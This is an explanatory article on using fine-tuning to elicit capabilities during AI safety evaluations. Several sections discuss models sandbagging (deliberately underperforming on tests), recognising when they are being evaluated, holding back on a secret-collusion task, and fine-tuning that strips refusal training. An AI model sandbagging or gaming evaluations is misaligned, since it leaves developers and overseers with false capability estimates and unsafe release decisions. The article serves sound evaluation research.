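# Fine-tuning as a way to elicit capabilities and test safety in AI models

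## What capability elicitation is and where fine-tuning fits

Capability elicitation means trying to get an AI model to perform a task as well as it can, so that a low test score is evidence that the model can't do the task. Fine-tuning is one way to do this. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets by training it on large amounts of text. Fine-tuning a finished model means training it a little more, on a much smaller and narrower set of examples. Companies mostly do this to make a product better at some job. Evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities and other flaws, do it because a short round of training on a task sometimes gets a model to do what no prompt had got it to do.

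Developers act on the results of such tests. If a model looks very capable at hacking or biology, its developer may make it decline that kind of work for the general public, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains. A developer may also treat a low score as a reason to skip this precaution. If the low score is wrong, the developer may release the model without appropriate safeguards, adequate monitoring or the necessary limits on access, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS.

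A high score is stronger evidence that a model can do a task than a low score is that it can't. A success is close to conclusive if the answers had not leaked into the training data and the scoring works. A failure could also mean that the tester went about it badly, so the claim "this model cannot do X" is only as reliable as the tester's attempt to get the model to do X.

### Capability, propensity and the elicitation gap

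A capability is something a model is able to do, while a propensity is something it tends to do. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a set of commitments for companies that build the most advanced general-purpose models, lists offensive hacking and the automation of AI research as capabilities, and lawlessness and collusion with other AI systems as propensities. The two categories can overlap. The Code lists unreliable performance as a propensity, but a model that writes working attack software one time in twenty is still able to write it, and an attacker can get that software by running the model repeatedly.

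*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, offers a working definition of a capability evaluation in place of an exact distinction. Under this definition, a capability evaluation produces an upper limit on the score that particular models will reach on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. The developer picks the measure (say, how many hidden back doors a model inserts into company code each month), builds a test task that resembles it, elicits the best performance it can on that task, and extrapolates from that result to the measure. The developer needs the model's best performance because its typical performance can't establish an upper limit.

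The elicitation gap is the difference between the score a model got on an evaluation and the score it could reach with better elicitation. A single result can't show the size of the gap, because the better score is unknown until someone obtains it. *The Elicitation Game*, a paper that compares elicitation methods, notes that people have drawn hidden capabilities out of models, sometimes long after release. The gap can be large. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, likens the gains from elicitation techniques to those from using five to twenty times as much computation in training.

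### Ways to elicit, by the access they need

Prompting needs only the access an ordinary user has. The evaluator rewords the question, adds a few solved examples before it, tells the model to work step by step, or asks many times and keeps the best answer.

The next method is to give the model tools and scaffolding. Scaffolding is software that passes the model's output to tools such as a command line or a web browser, returns the results, and lets the model continue over many steps. An evaluator can build scaffolding for any model that accepts requests from a program, though this takes engineering time.

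Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so outsiders can fine-tune a closed model only if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service or grants special access. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on demonstrations, each of which pairs a task with a good answer for the model to reproduce. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers, and training adjusts it towards those that score well. RL doesn't require demonstrations, but it does require a reliable way to score answers and a set-up that repeatedly runs and updates the model. A fine-tuning service may not offer both methods. When METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, worked with GPT-4, OpenAI's service supported only SFT.

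Changing a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, requires the deepest access. In activation steering, an evaluator pushes these numbers in a chosen direction while the model runs. But deeper access doesn't guarantee a better result. In the experiments in *The Elicitation Game*, fine-tuning worked best, solved examples in the prompt did reasonably well, and activation steering was not effective.

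Evaluators usually combine several of these methods. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists fine-tuning alongside prompting, scaffolding, adjusted settings and attempts to break a model's safeguards. The institute adds that, even with these methods, it had a long way to go before it could claim to elicit as much from a model as a well-motivated actor could.

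### Three reasons for a low score

A model may score low on an evaluation because it lacks the capability being tested, because the evaluator elicited the capability badly, or because the model refuses or sandbags. A model sandbags when it underperforms on an evaluation despite having the capability.

An invented example shows how fine-tuning relates to each. An evaluator wants to know whether four models can find security flaws. The test has 100 short programs with one flaw in each, and the model must give the number of the faulty line. Each model gets 10 right. The evaluator then fine-tunes each model on 200 other programs with the faulty line marked, and repeats the test.

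| Reason for the low score | Answers before training | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks the capability | Wrong line numbers | 10 | 13 |
| Bad elicitation | Good descriptions of the flaw, but no line number for the scoring program to find | 10 | 70 |
| Refusal | Mostly "I can't help with that" | 10 | 70 |
| Sandbagging | Wrong line numbers | 10 | 70, if the training removes the behaviour |

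Before training, the model that lacks the skill and the one that sandbags look the same because both give plausible wrong answers, but after training their scores differ widely. A careful reader of the transcripts would have spotted the problem with the other two models without any training, though fine-tuning is still a convenient way to fix it and get a usable score.

The jump to 70 is good evidence that the model already had the capability only if 200 examples are too few to teach the skill from nothing, which is the reason for keeping the training set small. It also matters that none of the 200 programs are among the 100 in the test. The UK AI Security Institute keeps elicitation tasks separate from test tasks because a model trained on the test tasks will look more capable than it is.

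The 13 is harder to interpret. The model may be unable to find flaws, it may have needed more or better examples, or it may have kept sandbagging despite the training. Researchers estimate how often models keep sandbagging by building models with a known hidden skill, such as one that works only when the prompt contains a password, and checking whether training brings it out.

### Two purposes of elicitation

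Redwood Research distinguishes two things an evaluator may want to bound, and a fine-tuning run that is adequate for bounding one may not be adequate for the other.

Human-bounding elicitation estimates an upper limit on what a person could make the model do by prompting it, building tools around it or fine-tuning it. A test team stands in for the attackers. To trust the limit, evaluators need a team at least as good as those attackers, which is mostly a matter of labour and skill. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists, whom they probably outnumber and exceed in skill. No team can stand in for everyone who will ever work on a model whose weights are public.

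Generalization-bounding elicitation sets an upper bound on what the model might do by itself, without an attacker, when it receives inputs in deployment that the test did not cover. Something in deployment might trigger behaviour that the model never showed in testing, for instance because it sandbagged. The evaluator therefore needs a version of the model that behaves at least as dangerously as the original might.

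Developers usually elicit a dangerous capability in one of two ways. The easier way is to prompt a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful requests, which the developer can reuse for every dangerous task it wants to test. The other is to fine-tune the model on the particular capability being tested. Redwood Research's case for the extra work of fine-tuning depends on how widely the model underperforms. An aversion to harmful tasks will tend to show up throughout the helpful-only training, which can then remove it. If a model deliberately underperformed, or sandbagged, on only a few strategically important tests, that training would rarely encounter the behavior, and the evaluator would have to train on those tasks directly.

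Fine-tuning can still miss a dangerous capability. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains a model on five and tests it on the other five, one of which is secret collusion with another AI system. If the model does badly on the collusion task, it may be unable to collude, or it may be holding back only on that task, which the training didn't address.

How worrying this is depends on whether models sandbag in such a targeted way. Redwood Research judged in its post that models at the time were not capable enough to do so, and concluded that prompting a helpful-only model would be sufficient until that changed. Part of the basis for that judgement has since weakened. IAPS cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time. A model can recognise a test without failing it on purpose, and Alex Mallen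 of Redwood Research told NPR in September 2026 that there was fairly strong evidence against current models gaming their tasks in pursuit of a very long-term goal. Models could still underperform for more ordinary reasons, and fine-tuning on the task is a reasonable check for either kind of underperformance.

Both purposes appear in policy. Companies that sign the European Commission's Code commit to limiting the risks of under-elicitation and of a model deceiving its testers, and the Code lists fine-tuning as one technique for doing so. They must at least match the elicitation abilities of the relevant misusers, which is the same idea as human-bounding, and must also match the tools and scaffolding the model will have in expected use.

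### A margin for later improvement

An evaluator has weeks to work with a model, while users and anyone who steals it may have years. Davidson et al. (2023) call techniques that improve a model after its initial development "post-training enhancements", and they include fine-tuning on task-specific data. In March 2024, METR published example guidelines for evaluating models with such later improvements in mind. METR recommends aiming for the score the model could plausibly reach with later enhancement, because someone might steal or modify the model, users will try many approaches, and a developer might have tweaked the model to fail the particular tasks in the test.

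The evaluator doesn't have to do all of that enhancement in advance. They do at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools, then examine the remaining failures. Some have an easy fix that would work on any task, such as a bug that cuts off the instructions or an ethical refusal that a little fine-tuning would probably remove. The evaluator fixes these or counts the run as a success. Failures with no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a hard technical idea, still count as failures if an honest attempt to train them away on practice tasks has not worked.

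In the accompanying protocol, METR (2024) has the developer add a safety margin to the measured score to account for further elicitation or scaling, then compare the adjusted score with its danger threshold. For example, if the threshold is 60, the model scores 50 and later work could plausibly add 15, the developer should treat the model as having crossed the threshold. The right margin depends on the decision being made. A developer that publishes a model's weights has to allow for all the fine-tuning that others might do afterwards. Redwood Research points out that a developer that keeps the model on its own servers can instead repeat the evaluation as methods improve. METR's test for whether there has been enough elicitation before the margin is added is whether another team could "rapidly and predictably improve" the result.

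To estimate the margin, METR ran versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, from programming puzzles to server repairs. The raw model, before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, succeeded on about 5 per cent. OpenAI's June 2023 release succeeded on 30 per cent with the same simple scaffolding. METR then added better tools and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, that picked the best of eight possible actions at each step. This raised the success rate to 38 per cent, but the gain was not statistically significant. A margin large enough for a competently trained model would therefore be far too small for a raw one.

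The eight-point gain is only weak evidence of how much other techniques, tasks or models would improve. METR said it had left out some obvious techniques, including fine-tuning the model on human demonstrations of the tasks. It also thought that dangerous tasks might leave more room for improvement, since OpenAI had presumably put less work into them. The models are also now several generations old.

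METR called the guidelines informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation using them. Its resource page still listed them as v0.1 in November 2025, and no revision seems to have appeared since, but METR's practice has changed. A margin calculated from models that try their best does not cover a model that holds back. For GPT-5, according to METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025), METR used an AI review of the model's reasoning to look for strategic underperformance and had OpenAI answer a checklist on whether the measured capabilities might be misleading.

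## Why a small training set can reveal what prompts miss

A language model gets most of its skills from pretraining, the first phase of training, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of writing. That collection contains expert answers, wrong answers and refusals, and the model learns to write all of them. Later training mostly determines which of them it writes in reply to a given request, so a model can be good at a task and almost never show it. A short fine-tuning run can change how often the skill appears, and it needs little data because the model already has the skill.

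Evaluators rely on this claim when they treat a jump in score after fine-tuning as evidence about the original model. The claim holds better for some tasks than for others, and a small calculation shows why.

### A model with two modes

The following model is an illustration, far simpler than any real network. Suppose a model answers a task competently with probability g and poorly the rest of the time. A single adjustable number, z, sets that probability:

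g = sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

At z = 0, the model is competent half the time. At z = −7, g is about 0.0009, so about one answer in 1,100 is competent. An evaluator who reads a few dozen answers will probably see only poor ones and conclude that the model can't do the task.

The evaluator now fine-tunes the model on a demonstration. SFT changes z in proportion to a gradient, which is the rate at which the logarithm of the demonstration's probability rises as z rises. Let c be the probability that the competent mode would write exactly this demonstration, and p the probability that the poor mode would. The model as a whole writes it with probability g·c + (1 − g)·p, and differentiating the logarithm gives:

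gradient = r − g, where r = g·c / (g·c + (1 − g)·p)

Here r is the probability, given the demonstration, that the competent mode produced it. If the demonstration is much more likely under the competent mode, r is close to 1 and the gradient is close to 1 − g. When g = 0.0009, the gradient is about 0.9991, nearly its maximum. The gradient is largest when competent answers are rarest because the logarithm responds to relative changes, and a small increase in a tiny probability is a large relative change.

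"Far likelier" means that c/p must be much larger than (1 − g)/g, which is about 1,100 here. Long answers meet this condition easily. If the competent mode gives each word of a 200-word answer a probability 10 per cent higher than the poor mode does, c/p for the whole answer is 1.1^200, or about 190 million.

Suppose each demonstration moves z by 0.5 times the gradient:

| Demonstrations | z | Probability of a competent answer (g) |
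|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7.0 | 0.0009 |
| 4 | −5.0 | 0.007 |
| 8 | −3.0 | 0.05 |
| 12 | −1.2 | 0.23 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 0.71 |

Sixteen demonstrations raise the model's rate of competent answers from one in 1,100 to about one in two. The step of 0.5 is arbitrary, and halving it would roughly double the number of demonstrations needed. With any step size, though, that number grows only with the logarithm of how rare competent answers are at the start. If they were ten times rarer, the evaluator would need about five more demonstrations. An evaluator can also stop too early, because 95 per cent of the answers are still poor after eight demonstrations.

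Teaching a new skill is different because neither mode is competent at it. Both modes are about equally likely to write the demonstration, so r is about equal to g and the gradient on z is about zero. Training has to change the weights that determine what the model writes in each mode, and the demonstrations have to supply the content of the skill. Sixteen translated sentences might get a model that already knows Finnish to start translating it, but they are too few to teach a model the language.

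### What a prompt lacks by comparison

Solved examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting) also raise the odds of a competent answer, but only for that one conversation. This is often sufficient, because the most likely continuation of a page of good answers is another good answer, unless the model's later training has made such an answer less likely.

A developer may have trained a model to refuse a topic however the user asks, and prompting doesn't remove that training. Roger (2025) writes in *Eliciting the capabilities of scheming LLMs* that it is very hard to use prompts to get help from a model trained to refuse harmful requests, but that fine-tuning it on just ten harmful examples is enough. Fine-tuning also seems to recover skills that researchers have hidden on purpose. Greenblatt and Roger (2024) found in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* that training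 on a few high-quality demonstrations often brought these skills out in full.

Prompting has practical limits too. A model can read only so much text at once, so a thousand long demonstrations won't fit in a prompt. The evaluator also has to find a good wording by trial and error, with little to indicate what to change next, whereas in fine-tuning the gradient indicates how to adjust every weight at once. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) describes prompting as a search among the behaviours a fixed model can produce, and fine-tuning as a way to change which behaviours it can produce.

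This last point also leads to the main objection to fine-tuning as a test. Fine-tuning can change what a model is able to do, so the test may measure the effect of the training rather than the abilities the model already had.

### Why real runs often need hundreds or thousands of examples

If sixteen demonstrations were generally enough, nobody would collect thousands. The two-mode model itself suggests a few reasons why people do.

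Short answers carry little information. Suppose a multiple-choice test has four options, and the competent mode picks the right letter with probability 0.9 while the poor mode guesses, with probability 0.25. The ratio c/p is then 3.6, compared with 1,100 before. At z = −7 the gradient falls from nearly 1 to about 0.002, and with the same step size the model needs about 870 examples to reach g = 0.5. Roger reports a similar pattern in experiments on hidden skills. About a dozen correct programs were enough to restore programming performance, but multiple-choice questions could take several hundred correct labels, which he attributes to the small number of bits in each answer.

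Long tasks require reliability at every step. If a task has 50 steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.9, it finishes the task about 0.5 per cent of the time. At 0.99 per step, it finishes about 60 per cent of the time. In the two-mode model, about 35 one-step demonstrations bring g to 0.9, but raising it to 0.99 takes about 180 more, because the gradient 1 − g shrinks as g approaches 1. A long demonstration helps because it contains many steps, but those steps are of different kinds, and practice at reading error messages may do little to teach the model to save files.

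Tool use adds conventions that the model may never have seen, such as the exact syntax of the evaluator's commands, and it has to learn these even if it already has the underlying skill. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) analyse a similar, simplified case. A task involves n separate concepts, each training example shows one of them at random, and the model has to see every concept at least once. The expected number of examples is n times (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n). For 100 conventions, that is about 519 examples, most of which repeat conventions the model has already seen.

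Output format takes fewer examples to learn. Donoway and colleagues treat it as something a model picks up early, before the harder part of a task, and experiments on mathematics problems suggest that about 100 examples are enough. But an evaluator who trains a model on 100 examples and sees well-formatted wrong answers has learned little about whether the model can do the task, because learning to answer correctly can take a very different amount of data from learning the format.

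### How much does fine-tuning change?

The two-mode model assumes that the competent mode is already there. Researchers have argued for several years over whether this is true of real models.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied small models whose abilities they knew exactly. They built some with Tracr, a tool that converts a program directly into a network's weights, and trained others on strings from an artificial grammar. In one experiment, they took a model that could already count how often one symbol appeared in a string and fine-tuned it to count another. They made the two counts differ by the same fixed amount in every fine-tuning example, so the model could get them all right by adding a constant to its old count.

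Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning tended to produce this kind of minimal addition, which they call a wrapper, and rarely altered the underlying ability. Removing a few weights or neurons often restored the old behaviour. When a model seemed to have lost an ability, further fine-tuning on some of the original data revived it after only a few gradient steps. The same happened in language models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories.

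Evaluators hope for this behaviour because it means refusal training may hide a skill without deleting it. But the models were tiny, and Jain and colleagues limited their claim to fine-tuning with small weight updates, often ten to a thousand times smaller than those of pretraining. Heavier training could plausibly do more damage to existing skills or teach the model more new ones.

The best-known claim about full-sized models is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in *LIMA* (2023). It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with people. As evidence, they fine-tuned a pretrained model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers. The model was the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, according to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026). The resulting chatbot gave competitive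 results on a wide range of prompts, but they reported that it was less robust than commercial products and that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could often produce a weak answer.

Chat is an easy test to score well on because human and AI judges reward style. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024), a study from the data company Scale AI, used tasks with right answers instead. The team fine-tuned Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral models on 100 to 10,000 examples, depending on the task, and tested them on mathematics, coding, following instructions and questions that need several facts. Scores kept rising with the number of examples D, roughly in proportion to D^(1/b), where b is a constant for each model and task, so each tenfold increase in data multiplied the score by roughly the same factor.

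In their most telling comparison, they trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 on the 1,000 LIMA examples and, separately, on 1,000 school mathematics problems. On GSM8K, a standard test of such problems, the LIMA version scored 14.7 per cent and the mathematics version 46.5 per cent. Yet GPT-4o, judging the answers side by side, preferred the LIMA version's 84.4 per cent of the time. An evaluator who wants to know about a particular capability should therefore train the model on that capability and score it with something stricter than an AI judge's preference.

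Raghavendra and colleagues also had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew to its full size of 7,500 mathematics problems. They concluded that the hypothesis is at best an over-simplification. Scale AI goes further on its website and says its team refuted the hypothesis.

The milder wording fits the data better. Teaching would produce steady improvement over thousands of examples, but so would slow elicitation on problems with several steps, where the model has the skill and needs practice to use it reliably. One of the study's results points towards elicitation. The team wrote questions about 100 news events that happened after the model's training data ended. Fine-tuning on other questions that contained no new facts raised accuracy on the direct questions from 8 to 32 per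 cent. That training can't have taught the answers, so the model either knew some of them already or became better at guessing.

In 2025, s1 (Muennighoff et al.) and LIMO (Ye et al.) extended the small-data argument to reasoning problems. Their results show that a small dataset can be enough for the last stage of training, but not that reasoning takes little training overall. A small training set can bring out more in a model that has already seen a lot of mathematics.

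Part of the disagreement is about what "capability" means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) tried to settle this in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* by defining the complexity of a task, at a chosen score, as the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches that score. The program can use the pretrained model without counting it toward that length, but it must contain everything else it needs, such as compressed training examples, a prompt or added weights. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that many tasks that would otherwise need very long programs need only short ones once a pretrained model is available.

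Nobody can compute the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched for short ones, which gives an upper limit on its length. On GSM8K their untuned models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2 per cent. A program of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4 per cent, and much longer ones added little. This makes Raghavendra and colleagues' curves compatible with the hypothesis, because a short program can be enough to reach most of a score while the last part requires a much longer one.

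The result also limits the case for fine-tuning. The shortest useful programs were mostly prompts, and training on examples became the better method only at medium lengths. With a pretrained model that has no refusals or locks, a good prompt may elicit most of what a small training set would.

Other recent work supports this for simple tasks. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights can recover up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and that training thousands to tens of thousands recovers 95 per cent. These are tiny fractions of a model with billions of weights, which makes it unlikely that fine-tuning had to build the skill. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026), a study of a 1-billion-parameter model, found that minimal SFT was enough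 to teach the form of an answer, while reasoning improved later, during RL. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites evidence that forcing new facts into a model during SFT makes it invent things more often. Small training sets therefore seem much better at changing how a model uses its existing abilities and knowledge than at adding new ones, though the boundary varies with the task and the model.

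### Revealing a skill or teaching it

An evaluator still has to decide whether a particular run taught the model a skill or revealed one it already had. The distinction matters less if an attacker could fine-tune the model too, because a skill that 200 examples can teach is then nearly as worrying as one that 200 examples can reveal. It matters more if outsiders can't train the model. A skill the model already has might emerge through a clever prompt, or the model might use it unprompted, but neither can happen with a skill that exists only after the evaluator's training.

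Donoway and colleagues, based at the University of California, Berkeley and the AI company Anthropic, propose a way to measure the difference. Their quantity, excess description length (EDL), counts how much a model absorbs from its training examples that helps it with new ones:

EDL = (total loss on the n training examples, each measured just before the model trains on it) − n × (average loss of the finished model on new examples)

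Loss is measured in bits, and it is higher when the model assigned a lower probability to the right answer. In a hypothetical example, two models each train on 100 examples and end with a loss of 5 bits per new example. If the first model's loss stays at 20 bits for the first ten examples and then drops to 5, its total loss is 650 bits. Its EDL is that total minus 500 bits (100 examples at 5 bits each), or 150 bits. If the second model's loss falls evenly from 20 to 5 over the whole run, its total is about 1,250 bits and its EDL about 750, so it needed about five times as much information to reach the same final loss.

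Eliciting a latent skill takes few bits because the examples only have to indicate which skill to use. Donoway and colleagues give the example of "What is 2 + 2?", where "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all acceptable replies. One training example can show which kind of reply the task calls for. They argue that EDL per example falls steadily as the training set grows if the model already has the skill, but can rise at first if the model is learning it, because each new piece of the skill makes the others more useful.

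They previewed experiments on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, among others, with up to 14 billion parameters. In the most convincing one, they first taught a model multiplication in a different notation. This reduced the information it needed for the target task by a factor of about 10 to 100, and the pattern changed from that of teaching to that of revealing. When they shuffled the labels at random, EDL fell to nearly zero, so it doesn't just measure how much training took place. *Bits That Count*, which uses the same measure, reports that elicitation needs orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, and that a few bits in a single example can often unlock a large part of a model's best score. So far the method covers only supervised fine-tuning, and EDL measures how much prediction improves without showing how the model achieves it.

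Evaluators can also use simpler controls, for example in the hypothetical test described earlier, where training on 200 programs with marked flaws raised a model's correct answers from 10 to 70.

The easiest control is to repeat the run with smaller training sets, say 10, 25, 50 and 100 programs, and plot the score against the number of examples. If the model reaches 65 after 25 programs and then levels off, the training is unlikely to have taught it the skill, because 25 programs contain so little about how to find flaws. The number of examples needed is more informative than the shape of the curve, because a power law also rises fastest at the start, and in the two-mode model a latent skill can look absent for the first eight demonstrations.

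The evaluator can then give the same 200 programs to a weaker model. If its score rises only from 10 to 13, the training data alone can't explain the stronger model's improvement. Vergara-Browne and colleagues made an extreme version of this comparison, between a pretrained model and the same model with random weights. With the same adaptation methods, the best GSM8K score they could get from Olmo3-7B was 67.6 per cent after pretraining and 1.1 per cent with random weights. But the stronger model may just learn faster. Raghavendra and colleagues found that larger models gained more from additional data than smaller ones in the same family, so a gap between two models doesn't prove that the stronger one had the skill before fine-tuning.

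Testing on held-out topics helps with that problem. For example, the evaluator trains the model on programs with memory errors and tests it on programs with faulty password checks. Training specific to memory errors can't help much with password checks, so a large gain on them suggests the model already had the skill. Held-out topics also guard against shortcuts like the one in Jain and colleagues' counting experiment, where a model that added a constant to its old count would be right on all the training data and wrong elsewhere. A failure to transfer is harder to interpret, as with the collusion task earlier.

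The most direct control is to sample many answers from the untuned model and check whether any are competent. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) describes the easy case, in which the original model already produces the behaviour reliably and training mainly stabilises it. In harder cases, where perhaps one answer in 1,100 is competent, the evaluator needs about 3,300 samples for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. The task must also be hard to pass by luck. A model with no skill that guesses which line of a 100-line program contains a flaw will be right 1 per cent of the time, or about 33 times in 3,300 samples. A working attack on the flaw would be better evidence.

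One clear success is enough to show that a model has a skill, but a model that never succeeds in testing may still have it. A trained refusal or deliberate sandbagging could make competent answers ten or a hundred times rarer without removing the skill. For each tenfold drop, the evaluator would need ten times as many samples, whereas fine-tuning would need only about five more demonstrations in the two-mode model.

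## How an elicitation run is carried out

Most of the work in an elicitation run happens before and after the training, which may take an afternoon. Writing the test, collecting good demonstrations and reading failed attempts can take weeks. METR hoped that a small team with some experience could follow its elicitation guidelines within a month, but warned that the work would be labour-intensive.

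In a hypothetical elicitation run, an evaluator wants to know whether a model with 70 billion parameters can repair faulty spreadsheets. In each task, the model receives a small business spreadsheet with a broken formula and must return a corrected version.

### The claim and the test

The evaluator first writes down a claim that the run could prove wrong, for example that the model repairs fewer than 25 per cent of faulty spreadsheets even with the training, prompts and tools that a small team could add in a month. The claim includes the amount of effort because a low score after an hour's work is weak evidence about what a month's work would achieve. It includes a threshold so that the evaluator can't decide what counts as a high score after seeing the result.

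*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues), a protocol for planning and reporting AI evaluations, asks evaluators to register their plan before they start and to justify any later departure from it. Medicine adopted this practice for clinical trials because drug developers had an incentive to hide poor results. Registering a plan seems especially useful for fine-tuning, where the evaluator chooses the data, training settings and model version, and could use any of these choices to raise or lower the score.

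The UK AI Security Institute's structured protocol for elicitation experiments (2025) requires researchers to establish an appropriate baseline, choose the type of analysis, and run a pilot study. They must prevent data leakage, which is any overlap between the training material and the test, and allow for differences in kind between training and test tasks. During the experiment, they look for and fix egregious failures, check that the model uses its tools properly, and try all the prompting techniques that might help. They report negative results as well as positive ones, so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments. The institute's list of techniques includes prompts, tools and scaffolding but not fine-tuning, though all of these requirements make sense for fine-tuning too.

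The evaluator then finalizes the test, which consists of 200 spreadsheets and a program that recalculates each repaired file and checks the totals. The training spreadsheets have to cover different topics from the test spreadsheets. Suppose the evaluator has 3,300 files on 40 topics, such as payroll, rent and stock control, and picks the 200 test files at random. Nearly every test file would then closely resemble a training file, with the same layout and the same kind of fault but different numbers. The model could score well by memorizing the usual faults in payroll sheets, for example.

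Dividing the topics avoids this. The evaluator uses 25 topics for training, with 120 spreadsheets each, and 10 for the test, with 20 each. The evaluator uses the last five topics, also with 20 each, for validation, to compare versions of the trained model without using the test topics.

NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of nine countries and the European Union, lists tuning on the final test data among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a rule of thumb for adjusting prompts and settings, it suggests setting aside two to five items to explore by hand, 70 to 80 per cent for tuning and 20 to 30 per cent for the final score. An evaluator who split 200 tasks this way would have only 40 to 60 left for the final score, which would roughly double the margin of error compared with scoring all 200. With separate training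 demonstrations, the evaluator can keep all 200 tasks for the test.

### Demonstrations and the starting model

Each of the 3,000 demonstrations contains a faulty spreadsheet written out as text, reasoning that locates the fault, and the corrected formula. A demonstration is about 800 tokens long (tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes). People or a stronger model can write the answers, and the scoring program can check them all and discard the wrong ones. If neither can supply good answers, the evaluator needs another method, such as RL.

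Some correct answers are more useful for training than others. *Leveraging Reasoning Model Answers to Enhance Non-Reasoning Model Capability* (2025) describes an experiment that replaced a dataset's original answers with a reasoning model's. The model trained on the new answers did much better on several programming, mathematics and science tests, but the changed answer format may have made it worse at following exact instructions.

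Training on longer reasoning isn't always better. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Short Chain-of-Thought Mixture Supervised Fine-Tuning*, report that models trained on a reasoning model's long answers also pick up its tendency to overthink. Mixing in shortened versions raised average accuracy by 2.3 per cent. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026), randomly deleting a fifth of the steps from DeepSeek-R1's demonstrations raised the trained model's score on a hard mathematics test by a relative 5 per cent. Similar deletions from gpt-oss-120b's demonstrations did far more harm. An evaluator with two possible sources of answers should therefore try a small training run with each.

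The evaluator must also choose which version of the model to train. The released version is fine for spreadsheet tasks, because developers don't train models to refuse them. For a dangerous task, a helpful-only version is usually better. Training the released version would have to overcome its refusals as well as bring out the skill, and a low score could mean that it failed at either one. But a test of what customers could do through a fine-tuning service should start from the version those customers get. Under METR's guidelines, when several versions are available, evaluators should use the one that performs best or explain why they expect their choice to perform best.

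### Training and choosing a checkpoint

SFT adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the demonstrated answers. For a prompt x and an answer made up of tokens y₁ to y_T, the loss is the negative log-likelihood of the answer:

L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_(T−1))]

Here p is the probability that the model gives each token after reading everything before it. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, their contributions are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30 (using natural logarithms), so the third token accounts for about three-quarters of the loss. The sum leaves out the prompt's tokens because training on those would teach the model to write broken spreadsheets, and the evaluator only wants it to repair them.

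Training all 70 billion weights takes a lot of memory, because the training software stores extra numbers for every weight it changes. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheaper method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. Take a matrix W of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or 16,777,216 in all. LoRA adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

W_new = W + s · B · A

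B has 4,096 rows and r columns, A has r rows and 4,096 columns, and s is a fixed scaling number. The rank, r, limits how complicated the correction can be. At rank 32, A and B have 131,072 weights each, so the evaluator trains 262,144 weights, about 1.6 per cent of the number in the original matrix. B normally starts as all zeros, so the model behaves as before until training begins. Deleting the two small matrices restores the original model.

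This saving may make elicitation less effective. METR suspected that OpenAI's fine-tuning service used a method of this general kind, and thought that full access to the weights might produce substantially stronger results.

The evaluator makes three passes (epochs) through the demonstrations and saves a copy of the model (a checkpoint) after each. Suppose the three checkpoints repair 30, 44 and 39 of the 100 validation spreadsheets, so the evaluator keeps the second. The third may have scored lower because the model had begun memorising particular spreadsheets in the training data, even though its loss on that data probably kept falling. With only 100 tasks, the difference between 44 and 39 could also be chance. Because the evaluator picked the highest of three scores, 44 is probably slightly too high, which is one reason to take the final score from the test.

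The evaluator next looks for the best prompt and tools, again using only the validation tasks. For example, letting the model recalculate a spreadsheet before it answers might help. The evaluator should do the same search for the original model. Otherwise, the evaluator would credit fine-tuning with gains that a better prompt alone could have produced.

### What the run costs and what the score supports

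Three epochs of 3,000 demonstrations at 800 tokens each come to 7.2 million tokens. A common rule estimates the computation for training as 6ND, where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. Each weight takes about two operations per token to produce the model's predictions and four to work out the adjustments. For this run:

6 × 70 billion × 7.2 million ≈ 3 × 10¹⁸ operations

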